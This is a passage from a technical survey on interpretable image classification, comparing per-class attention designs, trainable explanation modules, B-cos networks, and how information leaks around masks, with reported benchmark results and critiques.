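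Under a strong penalty, most attention heads stop transmitting information. Of the 36 heads, only one is active at $\beta = 10$, four at $\beta = 4$, 14 at $\beta = 1$ and all of them at $\beta = 0.01$. The head still active at $\beta = 10$ seems to encode whether a patch resembles others in the same image. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 random patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. The more copies there were, the further the head's message shifted. Networks trained from two other seeds also had an active head that appears to respond to repetition.

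## Maps for each class, and modules trained on frozen classifiers

An attention map shared by all classes shows where the head got its features, but not which class those features supported, as in Fukui and colleagues' example of the terrier and seat belt. The classifiers SCOUTER and INTR instead compute a separate map for each class. Both change how the network computes its scores, which can reduce accuracy. Other designs freeze a trained classifier and train only a module that produces the map. Some of these leave the original predictions unchanged, but their maps then don't limit what the classifier can use.

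### SCOUTER: attention as the class score

With weighted pooling and a linear head, the score for class $c$ is $\sum_i a(i) M_c(i)$. All classes share the attention map, and only the local scores tell them apart. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SCOUTER*, reversed these roles:

$$S_c = \sum_i a_c(i)\, m(i).$$

Here each class has its own attention map $a_c$, while $m(i)$ is a single number per location that all classes share. Only the attention can favour one class over another. The network computes the score in three steps:

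1. A 1 × 1 convolution and a ReLU reduce the backbone's features to 64 channels with no negative values. The sum of the 64 values at a location is $m(i)$.
2. Each class has a vector called a slot. Small networks compare the slot with the features at every location, and a sigmoid turns each comparison into a weight $a_c(i)$ between zero and one.
3. The module pools the features with these weights and uses the result to update the slot. After three rounds, the latest weights give the class score.

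The map therefore affects the prediction more directly than it does in any design with a separate head. But Li and colleagues show only $a_c(i)$, not each location's contribution, $a_c(i)\,m(i)$.

The sigmoid also allows a class to win without pointing anywhere in particular. Suppose four locations have $m = (5, 5, 1, 1)$. A "dog" map with weight 0.9 at the first location and 0.1 elsewhere gives a score of 5.2, but a "cat" map with 0.5 everywhere gives 6.0. Li and colleagues discourage such broad maps with a penalty on the total attention of all classes:

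$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i a_c(i),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 shrank the average map for the correct class from 15.6% of the image to 4.8%, with no clear effect on accuracy. At $\lambda = 10$, the maps for very similar classes covered 2.6% of the image and those for dissimilar classes 0.4%. Li and colleagues present this as a sensible trend. It also follows almost directly from the formula, because a class can get a low score only by having little attention where $m(i)$ is high.

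A second version multiplies every score by −1, so the class with the least attention wins, and a bright map for a losing class marks evidence against it. For a photograph of a hen, the map for "cock" marked the neck feathers at a low $\lambda$ and the smaller wattle at a higher one. Ordinary attention maps can't show evidence against a class, but in this version the map for the predicted class is nearly empty.

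Li and colleagues compared the maps on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, using ResNeSt-26, a relative of ResNet, as the backbone:

| Map | Share of image | Map inside the object's box | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.4% | 77.6% | 0.719 | 0.502 |
| Per-location noise (Schulz and colleagues) | 6.1% | 80.2% | 0.669 | 0.504 |
| SCOUTER, $\lambda = 1$ | 15.6% | 84.9% | 0.751 | 0.175 |
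| SCOUTER, $\lambda = 3$ | 7.2% | 84.9% | 0.765 | 0.142 |
| SCOUTER, $\lambda = 10$ | 4.8% | 92.6% | 0.765 | 0.271 |

SCOUTER has a large lead in deletion, but the rows describe different classifiers, because Li and colleagues computed the post hoc maps for a network with an ordinary head and the SCOUTER maps for SCOUTER itself. If a classifier depends on a few small regions, its prediction changes quickly when those regions are removed, so part of the lead may come from a more fragile classifier. The effect of raising $\lambda$ from 3 to 10 is easier to interpret. The map moved further inside the object's box but deletion got worse, which suggests that the smallest maps leave out evidence that the classifier can still use.

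### SCOUTER's accuracy and the number of classes

The next table gives accuracy with $\lambda = 10$, averaged over three runs. Both data sets are limited to 100 classes.

| Backbone | ImageNet: ordinary head | Evidence for | Evidence against | Birds: ordinary head | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt-26 | 80.80% | 79.91% | 79.46% | 75.38% | 73.62% | 74.90% |
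| ResNeSt-50 | 81.58% | 82.42% | 80.66% | 77.39% | 73.97% | 76.00% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 82.55% | 82.51% | 82.67% | 78.04% | 74.28% | 76.43% |

On ImageNet, the differences are within about a point and go both ways. On the bird images, the supporting-evidence version loses 1.8 to 3.8 points, with larger losses for larger backbones. Bird species differ in small details, and with a shared $m(i)$, only the attention weights can express those differences.

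Li and colleagues also varied the number of ImageNet classes from 2 to 100 across a dozen backbones. As they added classes, accuracy fell at a similar rate with SCOUTER and with an ordinary head. Above 100 classes, SCOUTER's training became unstable. They suggest this is because it gets harder to find features that appear in every image of one class and in no other. SCOUTER is therefore not a usable replacement for the ordinary head on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

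### INTR: one query for each class

In *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reach a similar formula from a standard transformer. Their network, INTR (for "interpretable transformer"), builds on DETR, an object detector that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer. DETR uses a set of learned vectors, called queries, to look for objects. INTR replaces them with one query per class.

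In its simplest form, INTR compares each class's query with the features $x(i)$ at every location, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights $\alpha_c(i)$ that sum to one. The weights pool the features into one vector per class. A single vector $w$, the same for all classes, then turns each pooled vector into a score:

$$S_c = \sum_i \alpha_c(i)\, s(i), \qquad s(i) = w^\top W_v\, x(i).$$

The matrix $W_v$ is also the same for all classes, so only attention separates them, as in SCOUTER. But here the softmax prevents a class from raising its attention everywhere. To raise its score, a class has to put its attention weight where $s(i)$ is high. Paul and colleagues argue that the maps are faithful because two classes with identical attention would get identical scores.

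The argument holds for a single attention layer, but the network Paul and colleagues trained has six. Shortcuts carry each class's query past the attention in every layer. By the last layer, the query already contains image features collected by the first five, and these can reach the score without passing through the last layer's attention. They show only the last layer's maps. Two classes could have identical maps there and still get different scores, so the maps aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

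The other evidence for INTR comes mostly from example pictures. When the red spots were removed from a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, INTR no longer recognised the species. When the belly of a Baltimore oriole was recoloured to resemble an orchard oriole, INTR predicted an orchard oriole. The markings therefore mattered in those photographs. When all queries were switched off except those of two nearly identical butterfly species, the attention moved to fine wing markings that biologists also use to tell the two apart. A class's map depends on which other classes are available, because the queries exchange information inside the network.

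INTR's accuracy varies widely across data sets:

| Data set | Classes | ResNet-50 | INTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 525 | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Caltech Birds (CUB) | 200 | 83.8% | 71.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Fish | 183 | 71.9% | 81.1% |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Butterflies | 65 | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 89.5% | 90.4% |

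INTR loses accuracy on six of the eight datasets, and the average loss across all eight is 1.9 points. The loss doesn't follow the number of classes. Paul and colleagues note that it is 12 points on Caltech Birds but only 1.1 on Birds-525, where the photographs are cropped to the bird, and conclude that INTR does poorly with small objects and complex backgrounds. That would be a serious weakness in a method meant to find the relevant part of a picture.

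The baseline isn't matched either. Both networks start from ImageNet weights, but INTR's were trained further on COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes around the objects. INTR also has a transformer on top of its ResNet-50. Even with a much larger feature extractor, the vision transformer ViT-H, INTR reached 83.2% on Caltech Birds, slightly below the plain ResNet-50.

More classes make INTR slower. The network processes all queries together and compares each with every other, so 1,000 classes need a million comparisons in each layer for each attention head. Paul and colleagues expect this to matter when there are more classes than locations. A typical bird photograph has a grid of about 25 × 38, or 950 locations.

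### Learning to draw maps for a fixed classifier

SCOUTER and INTR both train the whole network. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) instead trains an attention mechanism to explain an existing convolutional classifier. The method is called L-CAM and has two variants, L-CAM-Fm and L-CAM-Img, whose names refer to feature maps and images. It takes an image and the class that the classifier inferred, and produces a map for that class. The training loss has three parts, which can be written as

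$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_1 L_{avg} + \lambda_2 L_{TV}.$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{CE}$ favours maps that preserve the evidence for the class. Alone, it would put little pressure on the map to remove anything, since the classifier learned from complete images. $L_{avg}$ therefore penalises the map's average value to make the map small, and $L_{TV}$, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring locations to make it smooth.

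Making a map for a new image then takes one forward pass and no gradients, whereas RISE needs many passes.

*T-TAME* (2024) extends trainable attention to vision transformers, since methods made for convolutional networks don't transfer to them directly. The paper applies the same architecture and training procedure to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16, all trained on ImageNet, and reports better maps than existing explanation methods produce.

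In L-CAM and T-TAME, the original classifier makes the prediction without the map, so its accuracy can't change. Both methods therefore suit a classifier that has already been tested and put to use. But the map is a post hoc explanation, like Grad-CAM's, and the head can still use background that the map gives a low weight. Baumhauer and colleagues' option of showing a BLA mask beside the original prediction has the same benefit and drawback.

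Because a trained module learns from many images what a good map usually looks like, it may miss what the classifier used in a particular image. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem because it calculates its map from the classifier's own features and gradients. If most wolves in the training set are recognisable by their heads, for example, the module may mark the head even in a photograph where the classifier relied on snow. Such errors would be most likely on unusual images, where people most need an explanation. The noise maps of Schulz and colleagues give this concern some support, because fitting the noise to each image located objects better than a trained network did, although the per-image fit also used the correct label.

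### Cross-Attention Stream: new pooling for old features

Torres, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-based pooling for interpretable image recognition*, also freeze the backbone and the classifier, but put the attention map back into the decision. Their Cross-Attention Stream runs beside the backbone and replaces global average pooling. It starts from a learned vector $q$. At each stage of the network, the stream compares $q$ with the features at every location, pools the features, and passes the result through a matrix $W$ to get the next $q$:

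$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Fq}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad q_{\text{next}} = W \sum_i a(i)\, f(i),$$

where the rows of $F$ are the feature vectors $f(i)$ and $d$ is their length. The last $q$ goes to the frozen classifier. Torres and colleagues train the stream on ImageNet for 90 passes with a standard classification recipe, and describe no extra loss for the map.

The stream can adjust how the network combines features as well as where it takes them from, even though the classifier is frozen. The stream's last $W$ comes after the final pooling and has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, about 4.2 million of the stream's 7 million parameters. For a linear classifier, multiplying the pooled vector by a trained matrix has the same effect as changing the classifier's weights. With equal attention and a $W$ that leaves its input unchanged, the network would be identical to the original, so this last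 matrix alone could account for some of the change in predictions.

The scores below, all in percent, compare Grad-CAM maps for each network with and without the stream. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network.

| Network and data | Pooling | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Average | 74.55 | 72.57 | 13.24 |
| | Stream | 74.70 | 75.53 | 13.50 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | Average | 83.72 | 52.85 | 29.57 |
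| | Stream | 83.51 | 86.38 | 45.29 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech Birds | Average | 76.96 | 65.71 | 6.17 |
| | Stream | 75.90 | 74.60 | 6.56 |

Accuracy stays within about 0.2 points on ImageNet and falls by 1.1 points on the bird dataset. Insertion scores improve and deletion scores get worse in every case. Torres and colleagues attribute the worse deletion scores to the test's unnatural, partly blackened images. Both results could also occur if the stream makes the classifier more confident on incomplete images, because the probability of the class would then be higher throughout both tests, raising both scores without any improvement in the map. This seems to happen with ConvNeXt-B, whose insertion score rises by 34 points and deletion score by 16.

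More importantly, these scores measure Grad-CAM and two related post hoc methods applied to the changed network, not the stream's attention map. Torres and colleagues show the attention map only in pictures, including photographs of greenhouses and wine cellars, which aren't ImageNet classes.

The attention map is also the same for all classes. Torres and colleagues tried a separate starting vector for each class, chosen at test time according to the original classifier's prediction. Accuracy was 74.68%, compared with 74.70% for a shared vector, and insertion with Grad-CAM was 75.54, compared with 75.53. The starting vector apparently has almost no effect, probably because each stage replaces $q$ with an average of image features, so the class can influence later stages only through the pooling weights. In INTR, by contrast, shortcuts carry the queries from layer to layer. Multiplying the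 attention weights by local scores, computed with the last $W$ included, would make the stream's map class-specific.

### The Attention Lattice Adapter

*Attention Lattice Adapter* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Attention Branch Network and uses the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A small transformer, the adapter, computes an attention map from the image and features from several layers of CLIP, so no one has to choose a single layer by hand. The method multiplies CLIP's final features by this map, and a new perception branch classifies the product, so the map affects the prediction.

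The loss is the sum of two cross-entropies, one from the perception branch and one from a second classifier inside the adapter, and uses only class labels. CLIP stays frozen except for corrections trained with LoRA, which replaces a fixed weight matrix $W_0$ with $W = W_0 + BA$ and trains only $B$ and $A$, thin matrices with few entries.

Training on labels alone tended to produce maps that marked only a few pixels. Hirano and colleagues therefore freeze the adapter in every second pass over the data and replace its map with ones. On Caltech Birds, they compared the results with post hoc methods and with versions that lack one component:

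| Map | Overlap with the bird's outline | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.161 | 0.430 | 0.209 |
| Score-CAM | 0.160 | 0.604 | 0.091 |
| Full method | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.007 |
| Without LoRA | 0.477 | 0.595 | 0.020 |
| Without alternating passes | 0.495 | 0.717 | 0.014 |
| Without features from several layers | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.019 |

On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with some object outlines, overlap was 0.379 for the full method and 0.218 for Grad-CAM. Insertion rose from 0.186 to 0.462, and deletion fell from 0.060 to 0.003.

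Only the row without LoRA keeps CLIP completely frozen. Its overlap is 0.22 lower, so much of the method's success depends on changing the features it explains. The alternating passes raised overlap by 0.20 but slightly lowered the combined score that Hirano and colleagues use, insertion minus deletion, from 0.702 to 0.697. The map grew to cover the whole bird but did not become a better guide to what changes the prediction. Half of the passes also train the perception branch on unweighted features, which teaches it to classify without the map.

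Hirano and colleagues don't report classification accuracy, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the adapter loses compared with an ordinary classifier on the same CLIP features.

### B-cosification: interpretable layers without a mask

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, fine-tune a pretrained network so that its ordinary computation yields a map for each class, with no attention module at all. They convert it into a B-cos network, an existing design that changes what each layer computes. An ordinary layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. A B-cos layer computes

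$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat w^\top x,$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one and $\cos(x,w)$ measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. At $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear layer. At $B = 2$, an input with a cosine of 0.1 produces only a tenth of the ordinary output. Weights therefore have to resemble the patterns they detect in order to respond strongly.

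Without constant bias terms, a B-cos network's output for an image $x$ is the image multiplied by a single matrix, $y = W(x)\,x$. Each class score is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the input pixels, whereas class activation mapping's exact sum goes back only to the last feature map. The B-cos sum still doesn't limit which pixels can affect the score. Because $W(x)$ depends on the whole image, a pixel that contributes nothing to the sum can change how much the other pixels contribute.

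The conversion starts with changes that don't alter the predictions, such as giving the first layer six colour channels instead of three so the explanations can appear in colour. Arya and colleagues then set $B$ to 2, remove all biases, and fine-tune the network on ImageNet for up to 90 passes. Their version differs slightly from the formula because they keep the ReLUs and don't force the weights to length one.

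| Network | Pretrained | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Passes needed to match training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 10 |
| ViTc-L | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | Not reached |

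After conversion, five of the twelve networks that Arya and colleagues tested were more accurate than their pretrained versions. Some of that gain comes from extra training. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with $B$ left at 1, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.6%, about half of the rise to 71.5% with $B = 2$. The well-trained ResNet-50 is a better test of how conversion affects accuracy, and it lost 3.6 points. With its newer weights, it was 4.8 points more accurate than with the older ones before conversion, but only 0.8 points more accurate afterward.

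For the ten networks that matched a B-cos network trained from scratch, fine-tuning reached that level 5.2 times faster on average. This figure excludes the original pretraining, which is reasonable if the weights already exist. Fine-tuning still takes 10 to 66 passes over ImageNet through the entire network, far more computation than training BLA's single filter for a few passes.

To test the maps, Arya and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how well each class's map picked out the photograph of that class. An attention map shared by all classes can't do well on this test, because it can't mark a different photograph for each class. The converted ResNet-18 scored 87.6%, against 21.4% for the same kind of pixel contributions in the original network. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. Keeping the biases lowered the score to 47.2%,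 although accuracy hardly changed (71.2% against 71.5%).

Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone and fine-tuned it on ImageNet images. Without training on the classification tasks used to test it, the converted model classified everyday photographs with 47.2% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for the original CLIP.

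## How information gets around the mask, and attempts to stop it

A mask of zeros and ones keeps the removed feature vectors from the head, but evidence from the removed regions can still reach it. A kept vector may already contain information from a removed region, because the backbone mixed the two before the mask was applied. The choice of regions can also reveal the class, since the network that made the choice had the whole image as input. Noise-based limits can have the same weaknesses when applied to late features, because they restrict information about a feature vector rather than about the corresponding patch of pixels.

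### What a late feature vector contains

The theoretical receptive field of a location depends only on the architecture. Each layer widens it by the filter's width minus one, times the product of all earlier layers' strides, which is why ResNet-50's field is larger than the whole image. The effective receptive field is the smaller area whose pixels noticeably influence the location. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

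A stack of 16 layers with filters three pixels wide shows why. Along one dimension, the theoretical field is 33 pixels wide. In each layer, a pixel's value moves one step left, one step right or not at all, so about 43 million paths lead to each output value. Only one starts at the leftmost pixel, while 5.2 million start at the middle one. If all filter weights are equal, about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 13 pixels. The theoretical width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective width grows only with the square root of that number.

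Trained filters don't have equal weights. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), which describes a network that turns satellite images into radar maps, points out that the effective field changes during training and therefore has to be measured. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) made a related measurement in image classifiers. They blanked out patches of an image one at a time, then all together, and checked whether the separate effects on the class score added up to the joint effect. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

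A small effective receptive field weakens leakage but doesn't rule it out. The mask's guarantee holds only if masked-out regions have no influence on the features it keeps, and if the background helps with classification, training favors features that carry background information into the object's locations. In a vision transformer, distance doesn't limit leakage, because every patch can attend to every other from the first block.

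### The same mask, applied late and early

In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) distinguish late masking, which acts on features computed from the whole image, from early masking, which excludes the masked regions from all of the network's computation. They report results for both on Caltech Birds (CUB), using masks from a segmentation network trained on human-drawn outlines. They also test on Waterbird200, which shows the same 200 species against backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier.

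| Classifier | Caltech Birds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Late mask | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Early mask | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuned transformer, no mask | 91.6% | 68.4% |

The mask's position in the network hardly matters on ordinary photographs, but it makes a difference of 14 points on those with misleading backgrounds. A picture of the mask would look equally convincing in either position. The late mask removes every background vector, but the bird's own vectors still contain enough information about the background to make the head misclassify the image.

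Late masking also leaves information from different parts of the same object mixed together. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, divided images of birds and faces into parts, pooled the features of one part at a time, and trained a linear layer to predict attributes such as bill shape from the pooled features. Their measure, part specificity, is the average precision when predicting from the part that the attribute belongs to, minus the average precision when predicting from the other parts. If features were local, the features of a wing would predict bill shape poorly.

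Low specificity can also be genuine, because a bird's head colour often does predict its wing colour. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with early masking, where the network processes each part in isolation. The backbones are vision transformers with frozen weights:

| Pretrained backbone | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
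| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, DINOv2's features for the wrong part of a face predict an attribute almost as well as those for the right part. Aniraj and colleagues report a gain from early masking of around threefold for birds and tenfold for faces. The average gain over the seven backbones they tested both ways is lower, about twofold for birds and sevenfold for faces, but every backbone improved. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of when the mask is applied, because the late version averages patch vectors while the early version reads a separate summary vector for each part.

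### A choice of regions that encodes the class

Suppose a selector keeps either the left or the right patch of a photograph, and a predictor uses that patch to classify the photograph as a dog or a cat. The selector processes the whole photograph, keeps the left patch for every dog and the right patch for every cat, and the predictor learns this rule. Accuracy can be perfect even if both patches show only sky, in which case a user would see a patch of sky presented as the evidence for "dog".

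In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training of a selector and a predictor favours such codes. If the image determines its class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises every feature that the selector keeps, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per image. In general, with $D$ features and $K$ classes, the selector needs at most $J$ features, where $J$ is the smallest number that satisfies

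$$\sum_{i=0}^{J} \binom{D}{i} \ge K.$$

A 7 × 7 feature map has 50 possible masks that keep at most one location, and 1,226 that keep at most two. The selector can therefore encode any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by keeping at most two locations, regardless of what those locations contain. With additional masks, it can also encode different levels of confidence, because the predictor can assign a different set of class probabilities to each mask.

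L2X did this when Jethani and colleagues trained it on all ten MNIST digits and let it keep a single pixel of each image. Its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the pixel's position must have encoded the answer.

In a related failure, the explanation omits features that determine which other features matter. In one artificial data set, the sign of the eleventh number in each example determines whether the class depends on numbers 1 and 2 or on numbers 3 to 6. A selector can use the eleventh number to choose the relevant group and then omit that number, because the predictor can infer from the group which rule applies. Across three data sets of this kind, L2X kept the deciding number in 24% to 62% of cases. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain, for whom a blood test for heart damage determines whether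 a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the blood test result that made the scan relevant.

### Training the predictor on random masks

The code works only because the predictor learns from the selector's masks. REAL-X, the remedy in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, instead trains the predictor on images in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each pixel. The pattern of the mask then contains no information about the class, so the predictor has to use the pixels themselves. The selector learns to keep a few pixels from which this predictor can give the right answer.

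The same idea gives a test called EVAL-X. A separate evaluator trains on random masks and then classifies images masked by the selector under test. Retraining a classifier on the selector's own masks wouldn't work as a test, because it could learn the code too. For MNIST, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8% | – |
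| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is close to guessing among ten digits. INVASE also trains its selector and predictor jointly. BASE-X, the matched baseline for REAL-X, uses the same optimisation but trains the two networks together. Training them separately raised accuracy under EVAL-X by 30 points. REAL-X's accuracy was 4 points lower than with the whole image, partly because Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the full model's accuracy.

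The EVAL-X scores for sparse masks need some caution, although the conclusion about L2X's single pixel still holds. In training, a coin toss decides whether to keep each of MNIST's 784 pixels. Close to half remain every time, so the evaluator practically never trains on an image with one pixel or even fifty. Some of its errors may come from this lack of training on sparse images and not from a code. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with 2,048 separately trained models, one for every possible subset, and found only small differences, but they used data with 11 features, where random masks cover every subset.

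REAL-X also loses 7 points under EVAL-X, even though its own predictor and the evaluator are trained in the same way. The selector presumably learned to exploit peculiarities of the one predictor it trained with. In principle, a selector can also determine the result by choosing the class itself. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat, the selector can choose "dog" and keep only the dog. Any predictor that classifies from the content of the kept pixels will then confidently output "dog". Those pixels are real evidence for that class, but the mask doesn't show that the selector had already chosen it.

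The chest X-ray experiment shows how misleading a jointly trained mask could be in practice. The task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones on 5,600 images, about half of each kind. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, barely above chance. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 images by whether they contained enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This was a stricter test than asking which map looks reasonable, but it still assessed what a doctor would need rather than what the classifier used.

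### What average pooling hides

In BLA, the head receives only the average of the kept vectors, which doesn't directly show which patches they came from. This breaks the code in the example with two patches of empty sky. If both patches have the same feature vector, the average is the same whichever patch the selector keeps, so the head has to give the same answer for dogs and cats.

However, the two vectors are rarely identical. Convolutional networks usually pad the image's border with zeros, so a patch of sky near the left edge can produce a different vector from one near the right edge. Wide receptive fields also mix information from each patch's surroundings into its vector. If the backbone trains along with the module, it can learn to encode the position, or even the class, in the vectors.

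Even with purely local features, a selector can signal the class through its choice of which content to keep. Suppose every photograph contains some grass, with the vector (1, 0), and some sky, with the vector (0, 1). A selector that keeps grass for dogs and sky for cats sends the head one of two averages, and a linear head can separate them perfectly. Yet the presence of grass or sky gives no information about the animal, since both appear in every photograph.

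BLA's selector makes this harder, because it scores each location using only that location's vector. It can keep grass in photographs of dogs but not in photographs of cats only if the grass vectors differ between the two, which means that information about the animal has reached them through their receptive fields. If each vector depended only on its own patch, the same grass would get the same decision in every photograph. BLA's mask can therefore encode the class only to the extent that its vectors carry information from outside their own patches. A selector that also receives a summary of the whole image lacks this protection. In the variant of BLA that added a global vector, the class could shift every location's score and so change which kinds of content pass the threshold.

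Average pooling is therefore a partial defence. One way to check how well it works, based on EVAL-X, is to train a second head on randomly masked feature maps and then give it the selector's masks. If it does much worse than the original head, the original has probably learned a code. This check can't detect leakage through the receptive field, because randomly kept vectors also contain information about their surroundings. To detect that leakage, one could give the head only vectors from locations well away from the object. If it can still identify the object, those vectors must contain information about it.

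### BagNets: features that can't leave their patch

Brendel and Bethge limit the receptive field directly. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with 1 × 1 convolutions in place of many of the 3 × 3 ones. These don't take in neighbouring cells, so the receptive field of the last feature map stays at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. As in class activation mapping, the class score is the average of the local scores, but here each local score depends only on a known square of pixels. The map needs no mask or selector that could encode the class. The squares overlap, so a single pixel contributes to several neighbouring locations.

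Restricting the features lowers accuracy. With 33-pixel fields, the correct class is among the five highest-scoring for 87.6% of ImageNet images, and with 17-pixel fields for 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. The ResNet-50 distributed with PyTorch reaches about 93%, but it was trained with a different recipe, so the gaps of 5 and 12 points are only a rough measure of the effect of restricting the features. BagNets are also slower, at about 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature map less.

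A BagNet can't use relationships between distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Ordinary networks may depend on these relationships less than one would expect. When the researchers scrambled the layout of images but kept their local textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise.

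A BagNet's map reliably shows background evidence, but nothing stops the classifier from using it. The most informative patches for the tench, a large fish, often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In another picture, the green edges of sliced cucumber led the network to predict "Granny Smith" instead of "cleaver". Excluding such patches would still require a mask, but a mask on BagNet features would remove almost exactly what it appears to remove, apart from the overlap at its edges.

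### Saccader: classifying from chosen patches

*Saccader* (2019) combines local classification with hard attention on ImageNet. An attention network chooses patches that cover only part of the image, and the classification network receives only those patches, so removed regions can't influence the features of kept ones.

The attention network, however, has access to the whole image, so its choice of patches could pass information about the class to the classification network, as in the example with the left and right patches. *Saccader* acknowledges that limiting the classifier's input leaves the selection itself difficult to interpret. An evaluator trained on randomly chosen patches would show how much of the accuracy comes from the content of the patches.

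Saccader was more accurate than earlier hard-attention models but less accurate than the best ordinary networks of its time. Looking at fewer patches also didn't make it substantially more robust to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors.

### AIM: masks at several stages

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, keep the backbone's wide receptive fields and try to steer the classifier away from the background by masking features at several depths. The backbone first processes the whole image. A second pathway then runs in the opposite direction, from the last stage towards earlier ones, and does the following at each stage $\ell$:

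1. A small convolutional network reads the backbone's features $S_\ell(x)$ and produces a binary mask $B_\ell$, using Gumbel-softmax during training.
2. Other convolutions adapt the features, and the mask removes some of their locations: $O_\ell = T_\ell(S_\ell(x)) \odot B_\ell$.
3. A classifier at that stage computes a loss from the masked features, so each mask has to preserve enough evidence for the class.
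4. The pathway enlarges the result and adds it to the masked features of the next, finer stage.

The final classifier receives the sum of all stages, so a location is missing from the final map only if every stage removes it. An optional loss, $(r_\ell - \tau)^2$, pushes the share of kept locations $r_\ell$ towards a target $\tau$. Training starts with $\tau = 1$ and lowers it gradually, usually to 25% or 35%.

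The clearest gains come on data with misleading backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish water birds from land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. The background matches the type of bird in either 95% or all of the training images, while the test set contains every combination equally often. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. TravelingBirds has 200 species, each with its own kind of scenery during training and random scenery in the test. Each backbone below started from ImageNet weights, and the ranges cover the different AIM settings:

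| Accuracy | ConvNeXt-tiny | With AIM | ResNet-50 | With AIM | ResNet-101 | With AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all match (worst group) | 39.6% | 73.6–78.1% | 41.3% | 40.1–52.2% | 36.5% | 38.1–38.8% |
| Waterbirds, 95% match (worst group) | 81.6% | 90.7–92.7% | 71.1% | 76.0–77.3% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5% | 71.0–77.4% | 50.2% | 64.0–65.2% | 19.5% | 44.0–45.1% |
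| Caltech Birds, ordinary backgrounds | 87.9% | 87.8–88.6% | 81.3% | 83.2–83.9% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

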